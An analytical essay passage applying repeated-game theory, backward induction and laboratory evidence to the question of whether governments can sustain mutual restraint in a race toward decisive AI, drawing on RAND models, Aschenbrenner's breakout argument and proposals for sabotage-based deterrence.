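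According to Oye, success in the study's cases depended heavily on the payoffs and on these problems of recognition and control. Fearon cites the study as one of those in which states appear to have failed to cooperate more because they could not agree on terms than because they feared cheating. Its conclusions are limited because it leaves out every arms race that ended in war, and so omits the worst failures of restraint.

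Downs and Rocke developed this work in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). They use "tacit bargaining" to mean trying to influence a rival through actions rather than diplomatic messages. For example, a state might delay a new missile and wait to see whether its rival does something similar. In their models, each side has only rough estimates of what the other is building and what it wants.

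This uncertainty makes it hard for a state to choose how much to hold back. If states' estimates of each other's spending are off by 10%, a rival probably won't notice a 3% cut, and if it does, it may attribute the cut to a budget problem. A 30% cut is easier to see but leaves the state exposed if the rival doesn't reciprocate. In AI, a three-week pause in training would be like the small cut, and closing a major data centre like the large one.

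### Three powers over forty years

The most direct test of reciprocity between great powers is Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street*, which studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. Goldstein and Freeman used records of diplomatic and military events, each scored for how cooperative or hostile it was. This gave them six time series, one for each country's behaviour towards each of the other two.

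They then used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series from the past values of all six. If past American behaviour improves a prediction of Soviet behaviour that already accounts for past Soviet behaviour, this counts as evidence that the Soviet Union was responding to the United States. Including China also allows for indirect effects, such as a Soviet reaction to warmer relations between the United States and China.

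Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the three countries and concluded that cooperative initiatives could draw cooperation in return. Their study is better evidence about governments than experiments with students are, because it covers four decades of relations between nuclear-armed rivals that usually had little trust in each other.

In their later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman set out two other explanations that such a study has to consider. One is bureaucratic routine, in which a government mostly repeats what it did before. The other is rational expectations, in which a government acts on what it expects its rival to do. They argue that earlier studies measured behaviour badly, used poorly specified models and paid too little attention to China.

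Common causes are harder to rule out. Suppose a war in a third country makes both superpowers more hostile, but Washington reacts in January and Moscow in February. The statistics will show Soviet behaviour following American behaviour, even if Moscow paid no attention to Washington. A study can control for the war, but only if its designers thought of it and could measure it. The records may also add a false link if newspapers report more hostile acts by both sides whenever relations are tense.

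Even in a famous case of reciprocity, it can be hard to separate reciprocity from shared interest. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and about a week later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps, both without waiting for a treaty. But a coup had nearly overthrown Gorbachev in August, and both governments were worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the country broke up. Gorbachev probably acted partly because of Bush's offer and partly because of this shared worry, and we can't tell from the order of events how much each mattered.

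Event data also don't capture the restraint that repeated games are meant to explain. When two players follow grim trigger successfully, neither defects or has to punish, so there is nothing to record. Two governments that never wanted to defect would produce the same data. The exchanges that are recorded are often diplomatic protests, visits and small military moves, where retaliating risks little and the loser can try again. How a government usually responds to these is weak evidence of what it would do if its rival had a chance to win for good.

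## Why a known last round undoes cooperation

If two players both know that a round is the last, neither can threaten to retaliate later, so they face a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Because both expect defection in that round, cooperation also breaks down in the rounds before it.

Suppose the players know that they will play the running example exactly ten times, and they value every round equally. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both defect. In round 9, both know that round 10 will bring mutual defection whatever they do. Cooperating therefore brings no later benefit, and defecting earns 1 or 2 points more, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round, so they defect in all ten. Each player gets a total of 10 points instead of the 30 from steady cooperation. Game theorists call this reasoning from the last round to the first "backward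 induction" and the resulting collapse the "last-period problem". John Nash seems to have been the first to notice the problem, in correspondence that Flood quoted in 1952.

The collapse can also be seen as a contest over who defects first. Against a rival who plays grim trigger for all ten rounds, the best plan is to cooperate nine times and defect in round 10, which earns 32 points. A rival who expects this does better to defect from round 9, and the first player's best reply is then to defect from round 8. Each player gains 2 points by defecting one round before the other, so the first defection moves earlier until both defect from round 1.

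Threats that players would not want to carry out can't sustain cooperation either. A player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round, which is what mutual defection pays, so no threat can make the future worse than mutual defection. Both sides therefore defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium, not only the subgame perfect one.

### What the argument assumes

Backward induction gives this result only if several things are true at once:

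- The game has a fixed final round, and both players know which one it is.
- This is common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.
- Both players are rational, in the sense that they maximise their own points, and this is common knowledge too.
- The one-round game has a single equilibrium, so rational players can finish in only one way.
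- The payoffs stay the same from round to round and include everything the players care about, so nothing of value remains after the last round.

The earlier the round, the more a player must know to defect. To defect in round 10, A needs to know only that it is the last round. To defect in round 9, A must also be sure that B will defect in round 10 regardless. To defect in round 8, A must be sure that B is sure that A will defect in round 10. Defecting in round 1 requires nine such layers of certainty.

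### A last round with something left to lose

*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1985) studies repeated games in which the one-round game has more than one equilibrium. The running example has this property if each side gets a third move, mobilising for war. If only one side mobilises, it gets 0 and its unprepared rival gets −3. If both mobilise, each gets −2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, at 1 point each, but so is mutual mobilisation, because a side that expects its rival to mobilise loses less by mobilising too.

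The players can now use the last round as a threat. They plan to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, but if anyone defects early, both defect until round 10 and then mobilise. A player who defects in round 9 gains 2 points at once but loses 3 in round 10. The threat is credible because neither side can gain by departing from it alone. Under this plan each player finishes with 28 points, compared with 10 if both defect in every round.

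Benoît and Krishna proved a folk theorem for repeated games with a known last round. With two players, it requires the one-round game to have, for each player, at least two equilibria that give that player different payoffs. If the game is then repeated enough times, the players can get as close as they like to any feasible average payoffs above their reservation values in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

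A second equilibrium is only one way to create a threat at the end. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) treat any repeated game as ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game", and show that cooperation depends on whether the end-game can hurt a cheat enough. In one of their examples, two players each pay into a joint bank account at the start, and it grows to 8 points by the end. Each then proposes a division, and they receive the money only if the proposals match. Defecting against a cooperator gains 3 points in their version of the dilemma, but the cheat can lose a 4-point share of the account, so both can cooperate even in the final round. They suggest that the gold watch some companies give retiring employees may work similarly.

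Cooperation may also change the payoffs. In *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) consider players who find defection less attractive the more they have cooperated. If players no longer gain by defecting alone in the late rounds, they can keep cooperating then, and the threat to stop can deter defection in round 1.

### A small chance of facing a reciprocator

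In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) dropped the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. For instance, a player might see a small chance that the other simply plays tit-for-tat.

A simplified calculation shows how small the chance can be. Suppose A thinks that B will play grim trigger to the end with probability q, and otherwise will always defect. With N rounds to go, A can either defect throughout or cooperate until the last round, as long as B does too. Against grim trigger, cooperating until the last round brings 3N + 2 points and defecting throughout brings N + 4. Against a permanent defector, trying to cooperate costs A 1 point. Cooperation is therefore worth trying when q(2N − 2) ≥ 1 − q, or

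q ≥ 1/(2N − 1).

With ten rounds left, a chance of about 5% is enough. A needs only 0.5% with 100 rounds left, but 33% with two.

If A will cooperate for as long as B might be a reciprocator, a rational B has reason to act like one, which makes cooperation more likely still. B's first defection would reveal that it isn't a reciprocator and end A's cooperation. Two rational players may therefore cooperate for most of the game, each keeping the other unsure, and defect only near the end, when too few rounds remain to make cooperating worthwhile. The number of rounds lost to defection depends on how likely a reciprocator is, not on the length of the game. A small chance of a reciprocator can thus lead rational players to cooperate, much as a small chance of a committed racer made the other players fearful in the arms-race model described earlier.

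This explanation is too flexible, because it can account for almost any outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, with a suitable small chance of irrational behaviour, a long finite game can have nearly any outcome that the folk theorem allows. They hoped theorists could still judge an outcome by how plausible the irrationality behind it was. Benoît and Krishna replied that a single kind of irrational player, one who doesn't care what happens, can support all of these outcomes, and that this player needs to be irrational only near the end of the game.

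Cooperation can also survive in a long game if players are content with nearly their best possible payoff, as the economist Roy Radner showed in 1980. In the ten-round example, a player who doesn't defect in the last round gives up 2 points out of 32. But Benoît and Krishna point out that a loss can be small compared with the payoff from the whole game and still be large compared with the payoff that remains when the player has to choose.

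### When the players are unsure what the other knows

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, kept the players rational and weakened only their knowledge of the number of rounds, T. The change can be extremely small. Neyman assumes that:

- The players always know T to within a fixed number of rounds, K.
- With probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to about εT layers ("A knows that B knows that A knows…").
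- The amount by which T departs from its average is exponentially small.

If T is 1,000 and ε is 1%, the players have ten layers of knowledge, more than most people could keep track of, but backward induction to round 1 would need 999. This gap is enough to restore the whole range of outcomes in the folk theorem, at least approximately.

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) reports an experiment that used a simpler version of the idea. One player received the true number of rounds in the game, and the other received a number that was five too low. A player who received the number 15 therefore knew that the game would last either 15 or 20 rounds.

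Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds. Once it continues past round 15, the player whose number is 15 knows it will end at round 20. But the partner, whose number is 20, thinks it might last until round 25. With the running example's payoffs, the better-informed player gets 8 points from the last two rounds by cooperating in round 19 and defecting in round 20, compared with 6 for defecting in both. So both sides can cooperate until the second-last round in equilibrium, although constant defection is also an equilibrium. Many players in the experiment cooperated beyond the round their own number indicated.

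Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, finds that cooperation is also possible when each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end. This holds even if the two deadlines are so closely correlated that the players almost have common knowledge of the end.

### A future that fades away

In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) studied games with no final round, in which δₜ, the chance of reaching round t from the round before, is always above zero but falls towards zero. Whether cooperation survives in these games depends on the kind of choice the players face.

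If the players have a limited number of moves to choose from and the one-round game has a single equilibrium, cooperation unravels completely. Suppose the chance of another round is 90% after round 1, 81% after round 2, and so on, falling by a tenth each time. After round 16 it is below 20%. From then on, a player in the running example gains at least 1 point by defecting and expects to lose less than 1 point from any later punishment, so both defect. That makes round 15 work like a last round, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning (backward induction) applies to each earlier round. The argument holds even though the game had only about a 3 in a million chance of reaching round 16.

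If the one-round game has several equilibria, and each player does better in some than in others, the players can threaten each other with the worse ones, just as in a game of fixed length.

The outcome is also different if players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to spend on weapons. If the one-round game has a single equilibrium and both players could do better than they do in it, some restraint is possible only when δₜ declines slowly enough that

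lim (T → ∞) Σₜ₌₁ᵀ 2⁻ᵗ ln δₜ > −∞.

Bernheim and Dasgupta also show that this condition is sufficient in an important class of games. The proof that it is necessary assumes that payoffs and best responses vary smoothly (they are twice continuously differentiable) and that the equilibrium is regular, which roughly means that small changes in payoffs don't make it disappear.

Small amounts of restraint are easy to protect. If each player holds back by a small amount x, each benefits roughly in proportion to x but would gain only about x² by cheating. Restraint of xₜ in one round is therefore safe if xₜ² is no larger than about δₜ₊₁xₜ₊₁, the expected value of the next round's restraint, which a cheat would lose. Taking logarithms gives each later round half the weight of the one before it, which produces the 2⁻ᵗ.

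Most declines meet this condition. In the example above, with chances of 90%, 81%, 73% and so on, the sum is about −0.1. The condition fails if the chance falls as fast as 14%, 1.8%, 0.03%, with its logarithm doubling each time. A declining chance can therefore rule out an all-or-nothing bargain but still allow a partial one. For example, two governments that could never rely on each other to stop training frontier models might still both train them a little more slowly.

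### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

A game's length might by itself increase cooperation, even if players know when the game will end. Dal Bó (2005) tested this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* by comparing fixed-length games with randomly ending games of the same expected length.

The experiment involved 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played for money with a new partner in each game. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was either 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly two or four rounds, and everyone knew this. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in each round, from their fourth game onwards.

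| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed, 2 rounds** | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| **Random, 2 rounds on average** | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| **Fixed, 4 rounds** | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| **Random, 4 rounds on average** | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Students whose games ended at random cooperated more at the start than students whose games had a fixed length, even though both groups could then expect to play the same number of rounds. The difference was larger by round 4. Students who knew that round was the last cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games, where the rate was about 10%, while those whose game might continue cooperated more than three times as often.

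Cooperation also fell with experience in the four-round games with a fixed ending, from 32% over all rounds in the first game to 21% in the tenth. In games with a random ending and the same average length, it was 40% in the first game and 46% in the tenth.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. When the game had a 1/2 chance of continuing after each round, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium under only one set. Both students cooperated in 19% of rounds under that set and 3% under the other.

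A known ending undermines cooperation less when players can respond very quickly. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues let players change their moves almost continuously and found that fixed endings led to more cooperation than random ones, probably because a player who defects early profits only until the other side reacts.

### How defection creeps earlier

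If people learn backward induction from experience, they should start defecting earlier each time they play. Past experiments gave conflicting results. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed data from five of them, with 340 participants in all, and then ran a new experiment at New York University.

Their students played 20 or 30 games of a fixed length, either four or eight rounds, and changed partners at random after each game. On the running example's scale, with R at 3 and P at 1, the easy version had a T of 5 and an S of −1.8, and the hard version had a T of 9 and an S of −4.7. In the table, "belief needed" is again how sure a player must be that their partner is playing grim trigger before they start cooperating. The other columns show how often students cooperated in the first and last rounds, in games 1 to 15 and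 then in later games.

| Version | Belief needed | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| **Hard, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Embrey and colleagues found that defection moved earlier as players gained experience, which seems to fit backward induction, even though first-round cooperation rose in both eight-round versions. In the easy version, cooperation fell sharply after round 6 in the first few games and after round 4 or 5 in the last few. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved earlier by about one round for every ten games.

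At first, many students switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settled on a threshold strategy: they cooperated until a chosen round or until the other side defected, then defected for the rest of the game. In the easy eight-round version, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. This made early defections rarer. But once most people play this way, each can gain by defecting one round before their partner, which pushes defection earlier. The two effects cancelled out, so the average round of first defection stayed at about 5.3. This helps explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree.

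The experiment's hard eight-round version and easy four-round version required the same belief, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. This is a reason to doubt the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. A longer game makes cooperation more valuable, while a player who tries it still risks being exploited for only one round.

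Thirty games were too few to show whether cooperation would eventually disappear, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after many games, although cooperation was still slowly declining. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round version faced the hard payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs seem to have mattered more than differences between the students.

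A known ending thus destroys cooperation much more slowly than it should in theory, and it may barely affect the early rounds. But experienced students cooperated in the last round only 3% or 4% of the time in every version, which is a serious problem if that round has the largest prize.

### How to judge a claimed last round

The first question about any claim that a rivalry is about to reach its last round is whether the rivals know the date. A forecast such as "within ten years" gives no exact date and leaves some chance of another round after each one, so the usual thresholds for δ apply unless that chance fades towards zero.

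For cooperation to unravel early, each side also has to know that the other knows the end date. If only one government knows when the rivalry will end, it can gain by cooperating until the final moment and then defecting. Its rival has no reason to defect early, so cooperation lasts almost to the end. Cooperation is more likely to unravel in advance when both governments have publicly announced the date.

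Cooperation also depends on whether either side can still withhold something or punish the other after a known end date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and both governments had known this for five years. But each could still respond to a build-up by the other after that date, so the end of the treaty was not the last round of their rivalry. By contrast, nobody knows when a decisive AI advantage would arrive, but the loser might have no means of retaliating once it did.

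## Whether a decisive AI system acts as a last round

The proof that cooperation unravels assumes that the players know when the game will end. It does not apply directly to a decisive AI system, because no one knows when such a system will arrive. Many people still expect the prospect of one to destroy restraint well in advance.

### The breakout argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks superintelligence, or AI much smarter than the best human scientists, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just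 as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems started improving AI very quickly.

He also expects the leader to be able to disarm a nuclear rival by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and shooting down any the rival still launches. This is the most important step in the argument for repeated games, because the victim could no longer retaliate.

Aschenbrenner then compares nuclear arms reduction with complete nuclear disarmament. American and Soviet agreements in the 1980s left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. Complete disarmament would be far less stable, because a country that secretly built a few weapons could threaten everyone else. He thinks a limit on AI would resemble disarmament if a lead of a few months were decisive. A country could break the agreement and take the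 lead with a secret crash programme, and even a country that didn't want to would fear that its rival might. He argues that taking the dangers of AI seriously would not solve this, because a government that understands those dangers also understands the consequences of losing.

Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disagrees with, points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. The view he is criticising holds that building a decisive AI system and using it are the same act, so the loser cannot build its own in reply. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* concludes that deterrence gives way to pre-emption, with each side under pressure to launch an unsafe system before the other can deploy one.

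A prize as large as a decisive AI system would make restraint harder. Whether it acts as a last round also depends on whether the rivals know when the system will arrive and whether their choices affect the date.

### If both sides know the date

Suppose both governments know that a decisive system will arrive at the end of year ten whatever they do, and that the loser will never be able to respond. Year ten is then a last round, with more at stake than any other. In theory, neither government will cooperate in year ten, so neither has a reason to cooperate in year nine, and so on back to the present.

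It is hard to see how governments could know such a date. The date would depend on research results that nobody can predict, and on how hard the governments themselves were trying. If both expected the system in 2035, each could try to have it by 2034, and 2035 would no longer be the last round.

### If the date is random and nobody can change it

Let h be the arrival chance, the probability that the decisive system arrives in a given round. Suppose h is the same in every round and neither side can affect it. If a government's patience is 0.95 a round, its discount factor is

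δ = 0.95(1 − h).

If each side also has the same chance of getting the system whether it has held back or raced, the prize adds the same amount to the value of cooperating and the value of defecting, so its size doesn't affect the choice between them. The system's arrival then affects the players' choices only by making later rounds less likely.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger requires δ to be at least 0.5, so mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if h is at most about 47%. Risk dominance requires δ to be at least 0.6, which allows h to be up to about 37%. The last column of the table shows how sure a player must be that its rival is playing grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile.

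| Arrival chance per round (h) | Average rounds until arrival | δ | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.86 | 9% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.76 | 19% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.67 | 34% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.57 | 61% |
| 47% | 2.1 | 0.50 | 97% |

Restraint can therefore survive even when both sides expect the decisive system to arrive in two or three rounds, but by then each has to trust the other a good deal.

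A round here is the time a rival takes to notice a breach and respond, so a faster response lowers h per round. Suppose a government values next year 95% as much as this one and sees a 90% chance that the system will arrive within the year. By the earlier formula for delayed responses, a rival could still deter the government by responding within about three and a half months.

These results conflict with the breakout argument because they depend on the assumption that racing doesn't improve a country's chance of winning. If racing does improve that chance, the size of the prize matters again.

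### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model in which racing affects who wins. In the model, exactly one of two countries will be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people in most or all work of economic or military importance. That country gets a payoff of A and the other gets B.

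Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either country is accelerating when AGI arrives, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

When the countries choose only once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

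(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

which means that the expected gain from accelerating alone is greater than the shared cost. If the shared cost is greater, the game is a stag hunt.

In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability h. (Abraham and colleagues write p for the probability that it does not arrive, so h = 1 − p.) In every round without AGI, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Each gets C (R in the prisoner's dilemma) if both keep to the baseline and D (P) if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F (T) and the other gets E (S).

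Suppose both countries follow grim trigger. On average (1 − h)/h rounds pass before AGI arrives, so restraint is worth

(A + B)/2 + C(1 − h)/h

to each of them. A country that accelerates gets one round's head start, after which both accelerate until AGI arrives. Working out the value of this and rearranging shows that restraint holds when

c + (C − D)(1 − h)/h > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(F − D).

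The left side is the loss from a breach, made up of the extra danger and the ordinary returns forgone in the race that follows. The right side is the gain from a better chance of winning during the head start and from higher ordinary returns in that round.

Suppose x is 0.3 and c is 2, and C, D and F are 3, 1 and 5, as in the running example. The table shows the largest winner's premium, A − B, at which restraint survives.

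| Arrival chance per round (h) | Largest winner's premium |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3,620 |
| 10% | 820 |
| 20% | 170 |
| 30% | 64 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 100% | 10 |

With h at 10%, two countries that hold back can each expect about 27 points of ordinary returns before AGI arrives. They can still sustain restraint even if the winner then gets 820 points more than the loser, because one round of acceleration raises a country's chance of winning by only 2 percentage points before its rival catches up.

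If h is 50%, the same head start raises the chance of winning by 10 points. The side that cheats also loses much less from the race that follows, since on average only one more round of ordinary returns remains. When AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, the limit is 10, the same as in the game played once.

Restraint in this example depends entirely on the countries being able to respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also consider the case where each country chooses a pace at the start and keeps to it until AGI arrives. With these numbers, restraint then fails at both 10% and 50% whenever the winner's premium is above zero.

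### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race with a random ending and a prize that depends on their choices. Players competed in pairs, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but increased that player's risk of a setback. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

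People often chose the unsafe option, and did so at about the same rate whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. They responded more to their rival. When a player was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose the unsafe option in the next round. Players also took more risks when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han had planned neither in advance.

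The experiment is a poor test of whether a random ending makes players abandon restraint, because its payoffs favoured unsafe play for other reasons. Each player earned 2 points a round when both were unsafe and only 1 when both were safe, so a single round was not a prisoner's dilemma. A very small lead also won the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always played safe would each finish with 59 points. A player who made one unsafe choice against a safe rival would finish with about 110, with at most a 10% risk of losing everything. These payoffs resemble Aschenbrenner's view of AI, in which a short lead may win everything.

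### If racing brings the date forward

In RAND's model, accelerating makes a country more likely to get AGI first but doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner, because the arrival chance h is the same at both speeds. Abraham and colleagues list this fixed chance as a limitation and suggest that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. It would presumably rise with effort too.

The next table keeps the numbers from the example and sets h at 10% while both countries hold back. It then lets acceleration raise h.

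| Effect of accelerating | Largest winner's premium |
|---|---|
| No effect on h, as in RAND's model | 820 |
| h is 20% if one country accelerates and 30% if both do | 578 |
| h is 50% if either or both accelerate | 260 |
| AGI is certain to arrive in the round when one country accelerates alone | 145 |
| AGI is certain to arrive in that round, and the accelerating country is certain to win | 58 |

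A breach is more tempting in these versions because the country that cheats is more likely to get AGI before its rival can respond. Racing also shortens the period in which both countries earn ordinary returns, which gives each a reason to hold back, but the temptation is stronger here, so restraint becomes more fragile. Still, when acceleration raises h from 10% to 50%, restraint holds at a premium of up to 260, compared with 20 when h is 50% whatever the countries do.

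Mutual restraint might also delay AGI. If it lowered h to 5% in the second row of the table, the limit would rise from 578 to 1,328. Restraint thus helps create the long future it depends on. Racing shortens that future, so two governments that expect each other to race may be right to think that little time is left, even if they would have had plenty of time had both expected restraint.

The last row models the breakout argument. It assumes that one round of acceleration is certain to bring AGI and victory, so the rival never gets a chance to respond. Restraint then survives only if the winner's premium is below 58 points, roughly twice the ordinary returns a country could expect from holding back. A government that thought the winner would rule the world permanently would put the premium far higher. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore follows if a breach can succeed before anyone responds.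 But if a breach improves a country's chances only slightly before its rival catches up, even a very large prize may not break restraint.

Secrecy makes a breach more like a breakout because the rival takes longer to notice it. In RAND's original version with h at 10%, the rival notices acceleration after one round. If the rival took three rounds to notice, the limit would fall from 820 to 189.

Impatient governments create a further problem. In RAND's model, governments don't mind how long AGI takes, so the average of A and B cancels out and only the gap between them matters. Suppose instead that each government's patience is 0.95 a round and racing raises h from 10% to 50%. If the average of A and B is more than about 75 points, both countries prefer an open race to joint restraint, because they lose too much by waiting for AGI. No threat of retaliation can produce restraint in this situation,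 which is called Deadlock. It can happen even if A and B are equal, so a government that expected AGI to benefit everyone greatly might be harder to restrain than one that expected little from it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a game that ends only when one of the players chooses to deploy AGI. In the strict winner-take-all version, the other player gets almost nothing, so each has to worry that its rival will deploy first.

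Developers' control over whether the game ends can also help restraint if the ending is one they want to avoid. In the race to disaster described earlier, Fudenberg and Koh make the risk depend on how advanced the leading technology is, as if disaster would strike once it reached some unknown level. Two developers that stop early enough may never reach that level, no matter how many years pass. A developer that expected to win permanently by going a little further would have a much stronger reason to continue.

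### Why repetition can make competition worse

A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a less hopeful conclusion about repetition. Root first models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do AGI-related "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions that could favour cooperation appear when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that do not do what their makers intended.

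The two RAND papers probably differ because of how one round affects the countries' capabilities in the next. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that has accelerated for ten rounds and then slows down has no better chance of winning than one that never accelerated, and its rival is just as able to punish it. By contrast, if one country sabotages the other by destroying its data centre this year, the victim starts next year with less computing power and less ability to retaliate.

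The earlier formula for a weakened victim shows how much damage sabotage can do before restraint stops being the better choice. If the saboteur gets W in every later round instead of 1, the threshold for δ in the running example is 2/(5 − W). With patience of 0.95, sabotage is better than restraint once W is above about 2.7 if the arrival chance is 10%, or above about 2 if it is 30%.

More rounds can make this worse by giving the saboteur longer to profit from its lead, and Tingley found something similar in the laboratory. This case falls outside Oye's condition that each round leave later payoffs roughly unchanged. Governments should therefore ask whether they would enter the next round as strong as they are now, as well as whether their rivalry will continue for many rounds.

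### What visible progress does to the arrival chance

Governments have to estimate h from what they can see. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that steady progress in AI has encouraged forecasts of AGI in the near to medium term. But time that passes without a decisive system is evidence against those forecasts.

Suppose a government thinks AGI is equally likely to be near, with a 30% chance of arriving each round, or far off, with a 5% chance. Its estimate of h is then 17.5%. After five rounds without AGI, the near scenario looks less plausible and the estimate falls to about 9.5%. Then a new model does something that would be four times as likely if AGI were near as if it were far off. The estimate rises back to about 17%.

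A warning of this kind makes restraint harder, but it doesn't create a known last round. It can't raise the estimated chance of arrival above 30%, the figure in the government's more alarming scenario.

Warning signs would work like a fixed final date only if both governments concluded that the arrival chance would become very high and stay there. In the running example, with patience of 0.95, an arrival chance above about 80% a round is enough. Potential losses in later rounds would then be too small to deter either side, so both would defect from that point on. If both foresaw this, cooperation would unravel back to the present, even if the arrival chance were only 5% today. For an arrival chance between 47% and 80%, steady mutual restraint would fail, although some weaker bargains might survive.

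A released model gives both governments much the same evidence of how close a decisive system is, but the clearest warning signs, such as a model that can do most of a laboratory's research, might appear inside one company months earlier. If only one government learned of them, restraint would be more likely to end in a surprise breach than to break down gradually.

Governments may also interpret the evidence differently. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with RAND, considers whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. Ambiguity does help restraint in one way, because two governments that disagree about the evidence can't easily reason backwards from the same final round.

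### Responding before the system arrives

Warning signs can also strengthen restraint by letting a government respond while it still can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The punishment comes before the breach succeeds, so it doesn't matter that the loser could do nothing afterwards. In RAND's model, a rival that reliably stopped a breakout would remove most of the reason to attempt one.

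Aschenbrenner expects much the same behaviour but thinks it would be destabilising. He describes a limited period, before one country pulls ahead for good, when its rivals would have strong reasons to disable its computing clusters. He would prefer the democracies to build a lead of about two years and, once they were clearly going to win, offer their rivals a deal.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a breakout depends partly on whether a rival could carry it out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a government that saw a breakout coming would have little option but to speed up its own programme, which might take longer than the warning allowed.

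A government that could carry out the threat would still have to decide which training runs justified it. If it mistook an ordinary run for a bid for dominance and attacked the data centre, the other side would see an unprovoked attack and have reason to retaliate. A single misreading starts the same kind of feud between two tit-for-tat players.

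## When an early lead lasts

Two tit-for-tat players in a feud can return to cooperation in any round, because the payoff table is the same as before the feud. Real rivals rarely start afresh. A country that loses a data centre to sabotage stays weaker afterwards, and one that pulls ahead can use its better models to speed up its own research. When gains and losses carry over, caring about the future can make cooperation harder, contrary to the usual advice about repeated games, because it gives a government more reason to fight for a lasting advantage.

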